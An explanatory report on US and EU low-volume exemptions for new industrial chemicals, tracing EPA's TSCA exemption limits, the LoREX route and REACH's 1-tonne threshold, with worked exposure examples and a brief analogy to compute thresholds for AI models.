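# Low-volume exemptions for new chemicals under TSCA and REACH, and their bearing on AI thresholds

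## How the United States and the European Union check new chemicals

The United States and the European Union regulate industrial chemicals before they reach the market. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the US law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which Congress amended in 2016. The EU law is the 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH), and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) handles most of the filings. Both laws require less of a company that plans to make only a small amount of a substance, and in the EU the company may not have to register the substance at all.

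Does a law fail to catch dangerous products if it has lighter requirements for those made in small quantities? Lawmakers face the same question when they place lighter duties on AI models trained with less computation.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Chemical regulators judge a substance's risk by combining its hazard, which is the harm it can do, with exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or the environment. A simple way to calculate risk is to divide the dose people receive by the highest dose thought to be safe. A result above 1 is a reason to act.

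Suppose people can safely take in 10 micrograms a day of substance A and 1,000 micrograms a day of substance B, which makes A a hundred times more hazardous. If the neighbors of a factory take in 2 micrograms of A and 1,500 of B each day, they get 0.2 times the safe amount of A and 1.5 times the safe amount of B, so B poses the greater risk. If the factory then makes ten times as much A, and leaks and waste grow in proportion, the neighbors take in 20 micrograms of A, twice the safe amount. A now poses the greater risk, although its hazard has not changed.

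*New Chemicals Program* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, lists 13 steps in EPA's full review. The assessments follow a rough order. Specialists first assess the harm a substance could do to human health and wildlife. Engineers then estimate how much of it will be released and how much workers will be exposed to, and other assessors estimate exposure for consumers and the general population. Reviewers calculate the risk only after these estimates are made.

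Regulators use annual quantity as a proxy for exposure. Nobody can measure exposure to a product that does not exist yet, but a company can state how many kilograms it plans to make, and an inspector can later check that figure against the company's books. Other things being equal, a plant that makes less also releases less. *Structuring Catalyst LVEs for Success Amid the Backlog* (2026), a law-firm article in the National Law Review, advises companies filing for low-volume exemptions to commit to a low production volume because that lowers the releases EPA will predict.

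Exposure also depends on how a chemical is used, though. A few hundred kilograms of a kitchen spray may expose more people than many tonnes of a substance that never leaves a sealed reactor. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) therefore added questions about whether a product is sprayed indoors or brushed on outdoors, how often people use it and for how long. Quantity also gives no information about hazard. A threshold in kilograms assumes that exposure will usually be low enough to make up for not knowing how hazardous the substance is.

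### The US route: a notice and a review

The US system starts from a list, the TSCA Inventory. According to EPA's *Basic Information for the Review of New Chemicals*, the Inventory holds the substances that were in US commerce when TSCA began, plus those that have since gone through full review. EPA treats a substance on the list as "existing" and any other as a "new chemical", even if it has been known for a century. Foods, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides fall under other laws.

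A company that wants to make or import a new chemical commercially must normally send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days beforehand. EPA asks for the substance's identity and structure, a description of the process, the planned volume, by-products, intended uses, and expected releases, disposal and human exposure, along with any test data the company already has. Before 2016, the company could go ahead when the review period ended unless EPA had intervened. Since the 2016 amendments, EPA has had to reach one of five possible findings on risk before production can start, and it can attach conditions or forbid production. GAO found that most reviews took longer than 90 days.

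The notice does not have to include a standard set of safety tests. The filer submits the health and environmental data it has and describes any other data it knows of or could reasonably find. The notice can be complete even if the filer has run no toxicity tests. In 2009 GAO reported that TSCA did not require companies to test the roughly 700 new chemicals that entered commerce each year, and that companies generally did not test them voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, summarized the arrangement as "no data, no problem" and complained in a post that the law sets no minimum requirement for data on toxicity or on what happens to a substance in the environment.

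GAO's finding predates the 2016 amendments, so it is fair to ask whether it still holds. On this point it does. The amendments changed what EPA must do with a notice once it arrives. They did not oblige companies to run a fixed set of tests first, and EPA's 2024 rule still asks only for what a filer knows or can reasonably ascertain. (Some commenters wanted a sharper definition of that phrase. EPA replied, as it had in 1983, that it could not give one.)

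EPA then fills the gaps. It uses computer models to predict a substance's releases, behavior in the environment and hazards, compares the substance with chemically similar ones, and uses cautious default values where exposure data are missing. It often has to do this because, by its own account, most notices lack some of the required information at the level of detail it needs for a refined assessment. According to EPA's *What Information Must be Submitted about New Chemical Substances?*, the agency can also demand further data, including new tests, when the notice and its own archives do not support a reasoned evaluation. In the United States, EPA therefore asks for testing case by case, after it has seen the notice.

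### The EU route: "no data, no market"

REACH, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is based on the principle that manufacturers, importers and users must themselves ensure that their substances do no harm. Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports 1 tonne or more of a substance a year must register it. To do so, the company must collect data on the substance's properties, or generate data where none exist, assess the risks and send ECHA a dossier. It may not manufacture, import or sell the substance until it has a registration number, according to ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021).

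Before it assigns a registration number, ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and that the company has paid the fee, and it rejects dossiers that fail. These checks don't establish that the substance is safe, and the quality of the dossier's contents is examined at a separate stage, called evaluation. The EU therefore gets more data than the United States does before a substance goes on sale, but in the United States a regulator makes a finding on every new chemical it reviews. GAO wrote in 2007 that REACH required companies to develop information on health and environmental effects, while TSCA did not unless EPA made a rule requiring it.

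Under REACH, companies must submit a standard set of data that grows with the tonnage of the substance, according to *Registration*, by Ireland's regulator, the HSA. The requirements, set out in the annexes to REACH, begin at 1 tonne a year and increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, which divides registered substances into four tonnage bands. Companies that register the same substance share certain data and submit them jointly, partly to reduce animal testing.

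ECHA applies the 1-tonne registration threshold to each manufacturer or importer separately, and a parent company and its subsidiaries count as different firms if each is a legal entity. Ten importers could each bring in 900 kg of one substance, 9 tonnes in all, and none of them would have to register it. The threshold also applies separately to each ingredient in a mixture, so a firm that imports many tonnes of paint registers only the ingredients that reach a tonne on their own. Polymers, the long-chain molecules in plastics and coatings, are exempt from registration at any quantity.

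### Two meanings of "exemption"

Both systems excuse small quantities from something, and writers on the subject use the same word for both. What they excuse is different.

The United States has no minimum quantity, so a company that wants to sell even 5 kg a year of a new chemical must tell EPA. For volumes up to 10,000 kg a year, the company can apply for a low-volume exemption (LVE), which has a shorter review, nominally 30 days. EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* shows that the applicant fills in the same form as for a PMN. EPA can refuse the exemption, and since January 2025 the company has had to wait for approval before beginning production. Previously, it could begin if EPA took no action within 30 days.

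In the EU, a company that makes or imports less than 1 tonne of a substance a year does not have to register it, so ECHA receives no dossier to review. The company must still classify and label the substance if it is hazardous, and a ban on a named substance can apply to any amount. But these rules depend on someone having identified the hazard, and registration, the main way the EU makes companies look for hazards, does not apply below 1 tonne.

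Set side by side for one company with one new substance, and leaving other exemptions out of account, the duties look like this:

| Planned quantity per year | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | Low-volume notice, 30-day review | No registration |
| 5 tonnes | Low-volume notice, 30-day review | Registration, with data for the 1–10 tonne band |
| 50 tonnes | PMN, 90-day review, no standard tests | Registration, with data for the 10–100 tonne band |

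Neither system is stricter for all small quantities. The US requires more below 1 tonne. Between 1 and 10 tonnes, the EU requires more data, while the US still offers its shorter review.

The low-volume route is also commonly used in the United States. Between the 2016 amendments and November 2024, EPA received 2,623 full notices and 2,573 exemption requests, of which LVEs are one kind, according to GAO. In fiscal year 2024, exemption requests outnumbered notices, 242 to 192.

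The distinction also affects what can be learned after a harmful substance reaches the market. If it entered the US market under an LVE, EPA has a file on it and decided to allow it, so the fault lies in the review, which had too little data, too little time or a wrong estimate. EPA keeps LVE substances off the Inventory, on a separate list, so they remain legally "new" and a second manufacturer must also apply. EPA can then consider the combined effect and ask the first holder to confirm that it is producing the substance, or to withdraw. In the EU, a harmful substance on the market at 900 kg a year may have no REACH file. Evidence on the US exemption is therefore much easier to find, and a shortage of known cases in Europe is weak evidence that there are few.

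### PFAS, PBTs and the trouble with an annual figure

Two groups of substances come up repeatedly in the dispute over small quantities. One is per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large class of chemicals built around carbon-fluorine bonds, which are among the strongest in organic chemistry. Manufacturers value PFAS because they resist heat, water and grease, and semiconductor makers use some of them. This stability also makes many PFAS, or the compounds they turn into, last a very long time in soil and water. Definitions of the class vary. EPA's exemption rules define it by three molecular structures, which exclude molecules with only one fluorinated carbon because these break down more easily. EPA holds that many PFAS have well-identified hazards, but that there is little data on toxicity or exposure for most of the class.

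A PBT is a substance that is persistent (it lasts in the environment), bioaccumulative (it builds up in living things) and toxic. PFAS are defined by their structure, not their behavior, so a substance can be a PFAS, a PBT, both or neither. Behavior is harder than structure to establish from a drawing of a molecule. When EPA's reviewers cannot score one of the three PBT properties, they treat it as possibly high enough to count.

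Persistence, more than any other property, makes quantity a poor proxy for exposure. An annual limit controls how much of a substance a company makes in a year, but the exposure of people and wildlife depends on how much is in the environment. For a persistent substance, that includes what escaped in earlier years.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 kg of a substance a year and 1 percent, or 10 kg, escapes. If the substance breaks down with a half-life of *T* years, the amount in the environment levels off at the yearly release times *T* divided by 0.69. With a half-life of one month, that is about 1.2 kg, however long the factory runs. If the substance does not break down, 300 kg builds up after 30 years, about 250 times as much from the same annual production.

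If a factory makes 100,000 kg a year of the substance that breaks down in months, and the same share escapes, the amount in the environment levels off at about 120 kg. The persistent substance reaches more than twice that amount at a hundredth of the annual volume, yet a rule that sorts by kilograms per year would give it the lighter review. Real cases are more complicated, because dilution and location matter and a substance in the soil has not necessarily reached people. But if the substance also accumulates in fish or human blood, the dose can be much higher than its concentration in water would suggest. Closing the factory would stop new releases but would not remove the 300 kg of the persistent substance already in the environment.

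## 1976 to 1995: the United States exempts small volumes and raises the limit tenfold

When Congress passed TSCA in 1976, it did not exempt small commercial volumes, but it gave EPA the power to do so. Under section 5(h)(4), EPA may exempt a manufacturer or importer from some or all of the new-chemical requirements if it determines that the manufacture, processing, distribution, use and disposal of the substance "will not present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Section 26(c) lets EPA make this finding for a category of chemicals, so a single rule can cover chemicals not yet invented.

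On paper, this was a harder test for EPA to meet than the one in a full review, because doubt about a substance was supposed to count against the company. In a full review at that time, EPA could restrict a substance if it showed that the substance would present an unreasonable risk. If EPA had too little information to judge, it could still act if the substance might present such a risk, or if companies would make a lot of it and either release a lot or expose many people. If EPA could show none of this, the company could go ahead.

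EPA had some discretion in interpreting "unreasonable", though, because TSCA did not define it. EPA concluded from the legislative history that it should weigh the probability and severity of harm against the burden that regulation would place on society. Savings in time and paperwork could therefore help justify an exemption.

### The petition of 1981 and the first proposal

Companies began filing PMNs in July 1979. On May 21, 1981, the Chemical Manufacturers Association petitioned for exemptions for polymers made from listed ingredients, intermediates that never leave the site where they are made, and any substance made at up to 25,000 pounds (about 11,300 kg) a year. EPA gave this history in its polymer rule (Federal Register, 1984).

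The association argued that the notices discouraged innovation. It proposed replacing EPA's review with a check by a "qualified expert" from industry. It also proposed a "pay as you go" approach, in which a company would file the full notice later, when it could better afford the cost and might have more data to report. A second trade group and an association of dye makers filed petitions for the same categories.

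In August 1982, EPA proposed an exemption with two tiers, at 1,000 and 10,000 kg a year. Companies would have to give 14 days' notice before production. In the upper tier, a qualified expert would also have to review the substance before the company applied.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and others asked for a public hearing on this proposal, and EPA held one on November 1, 1982. EPA's account in the Federal Register (1985) covers the environmental side's objections in a single sentence, which says that public interest groups "questioned the legal basis of the exemptions". EPA counted one environmental organization among the 52 written commenters and named no labor union. Companies complained that the qualified-expert requirement was so burdensome that the exemption offered little relief. EPA decided that it could not make the finding of no unreasonable risk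 without the expert, so it dropped the upper tier.

The legal objection had some merit. For polymers, EPA could cite their physical properties, and for most it required an average molecular weight above 1,000. Even then, it excluded seven classes, including polymers made from reactants containing halogens such as fluorine. A low-volume category depends instead on how much a company plans to make, so it can include chemicals with any properties.

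### 1985: the limit at 1,000 kilograms

The 1985 rule exempted substances made at up to 1,000 kg a year, after a 21-day review. EPA had lengthened the review from 14 days because its experience with full notices suggested reviewers needed two to three weeks to spot a problem. EPA chose 1,000 kg because that limit would cover about a fifth of new substances while keeping "a reasonable bound on possible risks". It also matched the European threshold for a full notification at the time.

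Only one company could hold an exemption for a given substance. EPA's risk assessment assumed that total production would stay under 1,000 kg, and several holders together could have far exceeded that. A single factory could also have bought the substance from several of them and used it all.

EPA also declined to bar classes of chemicals from the exemption. The dye makers' association had suggested barring certain dyes, including those based on benzidine, because their structures and test data pointed to serious long-term health effects, and several commenters wanted a general list of barred classes. EPA answered that such a list would take too much work to draw up and would protect people no better than the 21-day review.

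That made the review very important because, as EPA wrote in its own assessment, "nothing inherent in low volume substances limits their toxicity". EPA therefore combined its exposure estimates with a range of possible potencies. It expected most low-volume substances to pose little risk. But workers could face significant risks from even moderately potent carcinogens, nerve poisons or substances that harm reproduction. Consumers could also face significant risks from carcinogens of at least moderate potency in most of the uses EPA examined. Emissions to air were a concern only for highly potent substances, and a small number of chemicals could substantially harm life in streams.

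EPA argued that actual exposure at 1,000 kg would usually be lower than these estimates, which came partly from larger operations. A small plant could reach the estimated workplace concentrations only by making the year's supply in perhaps a day or two, and such brief exposure is less likely to cause chronic disease. Companies that spread a small volume over many months usually did so because the process needed careful control, which also tends to reduce leaks.

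EPA also chose a lenient baseline for the legal finding. It reasoned that the exemption had not caused a risk if a full review would have allowed the same risk. This is a fair way to compare two procedures, but it also means that the exemption could satisfy the law while having every weakness of a full review, including the lack of required toxicity tests.

### 1995: the limit rises to 10,000 kilograms

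Eight years later, EPA proposed to restore the 10,000 kg tier it had dropped, but without bringing back the qualified expert. The agency explained in its *Premanufacture Notification Exemption* (1993) that in 1985 it had lacked the experience to exempt that volume without an expert. Since then, its assessment methods had improved, and toxicologists could search by computer for known chemicals that shared a reactive part with a new one.

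The final rule, EPA (1995), set the limit at 10,000 kg a year, about 88 percent of what the industry had asked for in 1981. It extended the review to 30 days, mainly to handle more applications. It also allowed a second company to apply for the same substance if EPA could find the combined volume safe.

As in 1985, EPA's main argument was that lower volume generally means lower exposure. It added that very few of the substances it had reviewed between 1,000 and 10,000 kg had presented significantly greater risks than those below 1,000 kg. By then EPA had reviewed more than 25,000 new substances, up from about 4,000 in 1985, but it did not say how many were in that range or how many were exceptions. The risks were also judged by reviewers who often had no toxicity tests, so a hazard they missed would have looked like a low risk in either group.

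EPA's other argument was that lighter review of low-volume substances would free staff for higher-risk chemicals. In 1985, it had expected industry to gain most of the savings, estimating $2,190 to $6,905 per exempted chemical for industry and $91 for itself. In 1995, it expected the government to save more than industry. Assuming 1,000 submissions a year, it estimated annual savings of $1.3 million to $1.5 million for the government and $0.2 million to $0.4 million for industry, although those figures also cover three companion rules. With a fixed number of reviewers, an agency might well prevent more harm by checking low-volume chemicals quickly, provided that they really are less dangerous and that the quick check finds the exceptions.

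EPA's summary of the major public comments contains no objection that the 10,000 kg limit was too high. All six points it discusses were requests for easier terms, and EPA granted each at least in part. For example, it dropped a planned $2,500 fee and let low-volume applicants leave out exposure and release figures they did not have, which EPA would replace with its own cautious estimates.

### The exposure estimates

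EPA relied mainly on the risk assessment behind the 1985 rule and an earlier version from 1982, and did not do a new one for the higher limit. The exposure estimates that supported 10,000 kg in 1995 were thus largely the ones EPA already had when it judged that volume too risky to exempt without an expert, and the difference was that EPA had become more confident in its own reviewers.

The table shows the 1995 estimates alongside those for the old limit. The consumer and stream figures for 1,000 kg come from the 1985 notice.

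| EPA's estimate | Up to 1,000 kg a year | Up to 10,000 kg a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers exposed in manufacture (average) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Workers exposed in processing and use (average) | 12 | 141 | 12 times |
| Consumers exposed to a spray adhesive | 26,000 | 98,000 | 4 times |
| Consumers exposed to a shampoo fragrance | 440,000 | 76 million | 173 times |
| Highest modeled concentration in a stream | 0.53 ppm | 5.2 ppm | 10 times |

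Manufacturing looks fairly benign, since workers were exposed for about 5 hours a day on 62 days a year at both volumes, and a larger batch needed only a few more people. Most of the growth came from customers mixing the substance into products or using it in their own plants. The average of 141 covers all substances up to 10,000 kg, including those under 1,000 kg, which averaged 12, so the average for substances between the two limits must be higher than 141.

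Workplace air was also somewhat contaminated. Vapors averaged 6 parts per million and reached 72 in records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. EPA trusted these measurements more than the few estimates that companies had included in their notices.

Releases to water varied even more with the way companies used a substance. Manufacturing sent an average of 0.08 percent of production to water, with an upper bound of 0.4 percent. Some processing and industrial uses sent between 0.3 and 25 percent. For a company at the 10,000 kg limit, that works out as follows:

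- Average manufacturing: 0.08 percent, or 8 kg a year.
- The upper bound for manufacturing: 0.4 percent, or 40 kg.
- The cleanest of the higher-release uses: 0.3 percent, or 30 kg.
- The dirtiest: 25 percent, or 2,500 kg.

The last figure is more than 300 times the first, from the same annual volume. If a company made only 1,000 kg and sold it for the use with the highest releases, 250 kg would end up in the water, about 30 times the average release from manufacturing 10,000 kg. By EPA's own figures, then, a chemical's use can affect releases far more than whether its volume is above or below 1,000 kg.

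EPA also modeled the discharge from one site that processed 10,000 kg, and estimated stream concentrations from under 0.0005 ppm to 5.2 ppm. It assumed the median dilution among streams that receive industrial waste, so about half of those streams would dilute the discharge less.

For consumer products such as detergent additives, releases could equal the whole production volume, because all of the product goes down the drain. EPA considered the resulting exposure insignificant because the volume was low and the releases were spread thinly across the country. That is reasonable for a substance that breaks down, but EPA's summary of the assessment contains no estimate of how much a persistent substance would build up.

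### Ten times the consumers, each with the same dose

EPA noted that a higher limit would not raise the dose to an individual consumer. Manufacturers use a fragrance or an adhesive at the concentration that works, however much of it they make. If a shampoo contains 1 gram of a new fragrance per bottle and each customer uses ten bottles a year, each customer gets 10 grams a year whether the manufacturer makes 1,000 kg of the fragrance or 10,000 kg. The larger amount supplies a million customers instead of 100,000.

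The logic is sound as long as the substance is not in several products in the same home, but EPA's published figures don't follow it. Ten times the 1985 estimates would be 260,000 people for the spray adhesive and 4.4 million for the shampoo, but the 1995 rule gives 98,000 and 76 million. For the shampoo, dividing volume by people gives 2.3 grams of fragrance per person in the 1985 estimate and 0.13 grams in the 1995 one, although the amount per person was supposed to stay the same. EPA did not explain the difference, which may come from different assumptions about the product. The consumer numbers are best read as a sign that a low-volume chemical can reach a very large number of people.

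EPA made this point to reassure people about raising the limit, but it weakens the case for having a volume limit at all, at least for consumer products. If each person's dose is the same at 1,000 kg and at 10,000 kg, it is also the same at 100,000 kg, so a fragrance potent enough to harm its users at 100,000 kg would harm them at 1,000 kg too. The limit does affect how many people use the product, and a tenfold cut in the number of people harmed is well worth having.

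### LoREX: an exemption based on exposure

The same 1995 rule created a second exemption, which has no volume limit. A company qualifies for the low release and exposure exemption (LoREX) by showing that little of the substance will reach people or the environment. EPA explained that exposure measures risk more directly, while volume alone is "only an indirect indicator of exposures and releases". It repeats that sentence today on its web page *Low Releases and Low Exposures (LoREX) Exemption for New Chemicals Review*.

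The conditions cover each route by which a chemical might escape:

- Consumers and the general public may not touch or inhale the substance, apart from a small allowance for incinerator emissions. They may take in no more than 1 milligram a year from drinking water.
- Workers may not touch or inhale it either, but a company can meet this condition with adequate equipment, work practices or protective gear.
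- Concentrations in surface water may not exceed 1 part per billion (ppb), unless the company has data that support a higher figure.
- Incineration may add no more than 1 microgram per cubic meter to the air, as an annual average.
- The company may not put the substance in a landfill or otherwise on land unless it shows that hardly any could migrate to groundwater.

The top stream concentration in the low-volume assessment, 5.2 ppm, is 5,200 times the usual LoREX limit of 1 ppb. EPA chose that limit because it had very rarely found a new substance that raised concern for aquatic life at lower concentrations. The limit also fits the drinking-water condition, since someone who drinks 2 liters a day of water at 1 ppb takes in about 0.7 milligrams of the substance a year. At 5.2 ppm, the same person would take in 3.8 grams.

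LoREX is less strict about air releases from incineration, though. By EPA's formula, a plant could release about 103,000 kg a year from an incinerator stack before it reached the air limit, ten times the amount that a company may make under a low-volume exemption. EPA kept the right to require lower releases in individual cases.

The two exemptions are hardest to reconcile in their treatment of consumers. EPA excluded consumer exposure from LoREX because allowing it after only a short review would be inconsistent with the duty to find that the substance "will not present an unreasonable risk". Yet low-volume applications get the same 30 days under the same section of the law, and EPA's own examples for them included shampoo, paint and spray glue. The obvious justification for the difference is that the volume limit keeps down the number of people exposed, but it does not keep down each person's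 dose, as EPA pointed out a few pages later in the same document.

Volume is still easier to check than the concentration in a stream or workers' use of respirators. Some companies also told EPA that few substances could meet the LoREX conditions, but EPA disagreed. Both exemptions remain in effect, although EPA has since barred PFAS and certain PBTs from LoREX. In July 2026, eCFR's *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the two together.

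### The 30-day review as the safeguard

In its 1995 rule, EPA acknowledged that a highly toxic substance could present an unreasonable risk even at low exposure, and that a hazardous one could do so even at low volume if companies handled it carelessly. EPA relied on reviewers to catch such cases individually. They could refuse an exemption if the substance might cause serious health effects or significant environmental damage under the expected conditions, or if they could not resolve a question about toxicity or exposure in time. The company would then have to file a full PMN. EPA said that with this check, risks were unlikely to be greater than under the full process.

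The strength of that claim depends on how much a reviewer can learn in 30 days. EPA was confident that 30 days was enough to identify the few substances that needed a closer look. In the same document, it warned LoREX applicants that it would generally be unable to review test data thoroughly in that time and might ask them to suspend the review period. Under the old exemption, EPA suspended more than 12 percent of low-volume reviews between June 1992 and January 1993 to wait for information on exposure, releases or protective measures. These suspensions show that reviewers did not approve applications automatically, but also that many applications lacked information the reviewers needed.

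EPA could also revoke an exemption if new information showed that a substance was dangerous, but it had never done so in the nine years since the first rule. That could mean either that the reviewers had made no serious mistakes or that little new information had arrived, since holders had to report new evidence of harm but did not have to look for it. When companies objected that a revocation could suddenly interrupt their business, EPA replied that evidence strong enough to make it revoke an exemption would also persuade most holders to withdraw or reduce the risk voluntarily.

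## What a US low-volume notice requires and how EPA decides it

Suppose a small company wants a low-volume exemption for its new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. The catalyst is a metal bound to an organic molecule, and the company expects to sell 400 kg of it a year, as a powder, to two plants that make resins. The company has measured basic properties such as solubility and has paid for one safety test, for skin irritation.

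### The notice

The company files EPA's standard form online and marks it as an exemption notice. Under the current rule in the eCFR, it must identify the catalyst, its impurities and its by-products, and describe how and where it will make the catalyst and what customers will use it for. It must also include a safety data sheet and any test results it holds. It certifies that it intends to start production within a year of the end of the review. If it wants to keep any of this confidential, it must supply a second copy with those parts deleted.

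The form also asks for the annual volume. The company plans to sell 400 kg of the catalyst a year, but unless it commits to a lower figure, EPA assesses the catalyst at 10,000 kg a year because the exemption would allow the company to make that much. If the company enters 400 kg and marks the box that makes the figure binding, EPA assesses that amount instead, and the company needs a new approval before it can make more.

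EPA staff first check that the notice is complete, which typically takes two or three days. If something is missing, the 30-day review does not start until the company supplies it.

### Estimating hazard and exposure

Reviewers can learn almost nothing from one skin test about whether the catalyst causes cancer or kills fish. As in a full review, they therefore predict its hazards from chemically similar substances or with computer models. EPA groups new chemicals into categories with shared toxic properties, which speeds up the search for similar substances.

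For a catalyst, the reviewers have to consider the metal, the organic molecule and their breakdown products. EPA often finds significant toxicity concerns for at least one of these, according to the law-firm article on catalysts in the National Law Review.

EPA's engineers then estimate releases and worker exposure. If the company has not supplied or substantiated a figure, such as how much catalyst stays in a tank before cleaning, they use a default. The main defaults, which EPA published in November 2025, come from its exposure models, its descriptions of typical industrial operations, and similar documents from the OECD. If a low-volume applicant gives no exposure information, EPA generally assumes more exposure than even the most exposed people would have.

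Companies can submit their own data to replace the defaults, but EPA does not always accept it. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA* (2025) reports cases in which EPA preferred its generic scenarios to a company's data, and others in which it used assumptions more cautious than its own defaults. The firm, which represents companies that file these notices, calls such cases "not uncommon" but gives no count.

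The outcome can depend on the volume entered in the notice. Suppose the engineers assume that 2 percent of the catalyst stays in drums and equipment, and that the plants rinse it into one stream over 250 days a year. The stream carries 100 million liters a day, and similar metal compounds harm fish at concentrations above 2 parts per billion (ppb).

| Volume assessed | Released per year | Released per day | Concentration in the stream |
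|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kg | 200 kg | 0.8 kg | 8 ppb |
| 400 kg | 8 kg | 0.032 kg | 0.32 ppb |

The catalyst is four times over the level of concern at the default volume and well under it at 400 kg, although the company's plans are the same in both cases.

If the reviewers find no similar substance, they have no level of concern to compare with. According to the National Law Review article, EPA then treats the hazard as infinitely high, so any exposure or release leads to denial. Committing to a lower volume no longer helps, because 0.32 ppb is still a release. The company would have to eliminate exposure, for example by selling the catalyst as a liquid, which creates no dust, and promising that none will go into water. EPA can also require the company to exchange letters with its customers telling them about the restriction and their duty to follow it.

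### Grant, denial or suspension

EPA must refuse the exemption if the catalyst may cause serious acute or chronic health effects, or significant environmental effects, under the expected conditions. The same applies to its impurities, by-products and the substances it turns into in the body or the environment. EPA also refuses all PFAS and certain PBTs.

Because the rule says "may", a low probability of harm is enough, but the harm must be severe. A health effect counts as serious if it is likely to kill or disfigure someone, or to incapacitate them severely or for a long time. Environmental damage counts if it is irreversible, lasts more than a year or a generation of the affected resource, or is expected to kill members of an endangered species. A mild rash would not meet these definitions, but EPA must still conclude that the catalyst will not present an unreasonable risk.

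EPA can also deny an application without finding any such harm, if a question about toxicity or exposure would take more than 30 days to resolve. When EPA set the current limit in 1995, it said it would deny any application unless it could affirmatively find that the chemical posed no unreasonable risk.

A company that needs time to gather information can ask EPA to suspend the review. EPA (2024) made this easier by letting companies request suspensions of up to 30 days by phone or email. A nominal 30-day review can therefore last much longer. Reviewers may also tell the company that they can grant the exemption only if the company amends the notice, for example by adding a limit on use or disposal.

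If EPA refuses the exemption, it phones the company and then sends a certified letter with its reasons. The company can then file a PMN or a new exemption notice that deals with the problem. It can't have both under review at once for the same substance, but once EPA grants the exemption, the company can file a PMN to make larger amounts. The National Law Review article recommends the exemption as a first step for this reason.

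Suppose the company commits to 400 kg, switches from powder to liquid and promises no releases to water. EPA grants the exemption, and the company can begin production once EPA notifies it.

### What binds the company afterwards

The plans the company described in its notice are now legally binding. It may make the catalyst only for the uses and with the protective measures described there. It generally can't go back to selling a powder that workers could inhale. To change any of these conditions, it must file a modification and get EPA's approval.

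The rules on manufacturing sites are more flexible. The company can move production without prior approval if workers at the new site are exposed no more than before and the site either releases nothing to surface water or keeps the chemical's concentration there at or below 1 ppb or another level EPA has approved. It must tell EPA within 30 days of starting at the new site. EPA added this option in 1995 after companies said that a broken machine or a surge in orders could force them to move quickly.

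The company must also tell its customers which uses and controls the exemption requires, on the label or in writing. Suppose it learns that one resin plant has been rinsing drums into a drain. It must stop supplying the plant immediately unless it does two things:

- It notifies the plant in writing within 5 working days that the plant has broken the terms.
- It receives a written assurance within the next 15 working days that the plant understands the terms and will comply.

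If the plant breaks the terms again, the company must stop supplying it and report the violation to EPA within 15 days. EPA then has 30 days to decide whether sales can resume.

Before 1995, the company would have had to stop sales and report the first violation. EPA relaxed this after companies objected, adopting a procedure it already used in orders following full reviews. EPA may now never hear about a first violation that a customer promises to correct. The exemption rule also does not require manufacturers to inspect their customers, so these duties begin only if the company learns of a violation.

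If the company gets new evidence that the catalyst may not qualify, it must send it to EPA within 15 working days. It must keep records of its annual production and its compliance for five years, and hand them over within 15 working days if EPA asks. It does not have to report its production each year. Violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties, and EPA can go to court to stop production or seize the catalyst.

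### How EPA revokes an exemption

If new evidence suggests that the catalyst should not have qualified, EPA can withdraw the exemption in four steps:

1. The head of EPA's chemical safety office makes a preliminary determination and notifies the company by certified letter. If the company has not started production, it must wait.
2. The company has 15 days to object or to show that it tried in good faith to comply. If it was already making the catalyst and replies in time, it can continue.
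3. EPA makes a final determination within 15 days of receiving the reply.
4. If the catalyst does not qualify and the company did not act in good faith, it must stop within 7 days of written notice and can't resume until EPA has completed a full review. If it did act in good faith and was already producing, it can continue as long as it files a PMN within 15 days.

The last option favors the company. Even if EPA has concluded that the catalyst does not qualify, the company can keep making it throughout the full review unless EPA issues an order to restrict or stop production.

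In 1993 EPA proposed tougher terms that would have let it revoke an exemption after considering the company's objections. By 1995 it had not revoked an exemption in nine years, but it restored the older, softer terms that year because the fear of revocation alone might discourage companies from applying.

### Off the Inventory

Exempt substances stay off the TSCA Inventory, so a neighbor or researcher who searches it will not find the catalyst. Wiley Rein's *General Background on the TSCA Low Volume Exemption* (2021) notes that this can also be awkward for customers, who can buy the catalyst only from the exemption holder or one of its contractors.

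EPA posts a table of exemption cases, so the public can see which applications exist and what stage each has reached. But the company can claim the catalyst's identity as confidential and delete it from the public copy of the notice. In comments on EPA's proposed changes to its new-chemical rules, the Environmental Defense Fund asked the agency to screen out improper confidentiality claims before beginning a review. EPA refused a request of this kind in its 2024 rule, because screening would have required examining the merits of every claim. Confidentiality is a problem for full notices too, since part of the Inventory is confidential and the public sees only generic names for the chemicals in that part.

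If another company files a PMN for the same catalyst and starts making it, EPA adds the catalyst to the Inventory. The catalyst is then no longer a "new" chemical, and the first company no longer has to follow the terms of its exemption, including the 400 kg limit. By February 2024, more than 460 low-volume and LoREX exemptions were for substances that had since been added to the Inventory. Other EPA rules may apply to these substances, and the exemption holders may not know about them. About 125 of the substances were on the confidential part of the Inventory, and EPA said it would begin telling exemption holders when its resources allowed.

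### Is the low-volume review weaker?

The two routes differ in what EPA must find and in what it can do when it is unsure:

| | Low-volume exemption | PMN |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needed for approval | "Will not present an unreasonable risk" | "Not likely to present an unreasonable risk", if EPA sets no restrictions |
| If EPA has too little information | It refuses, or the company amends its notice | It can allow production with restrictions, or forbid it until the company has done tests |
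| Testing by order | Not available | Available |
| Annual volume after approval | At most 10,000 kg | No general limit |
| Who can make the substance | The holder, for the approved uses | Any company once it is on the Inventory, subject to EPA's orders and rules |

Practitioners who file these notices argue that the exemption is the harder test to pass. The National Law Review article says that low-volume notices go through the same review as PMNs and "must clear a higher bar". Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell, similarly says in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* (2025) that both routes involve the same core analysis of the chemical's hazards and how people and the environment might be exposed to it.

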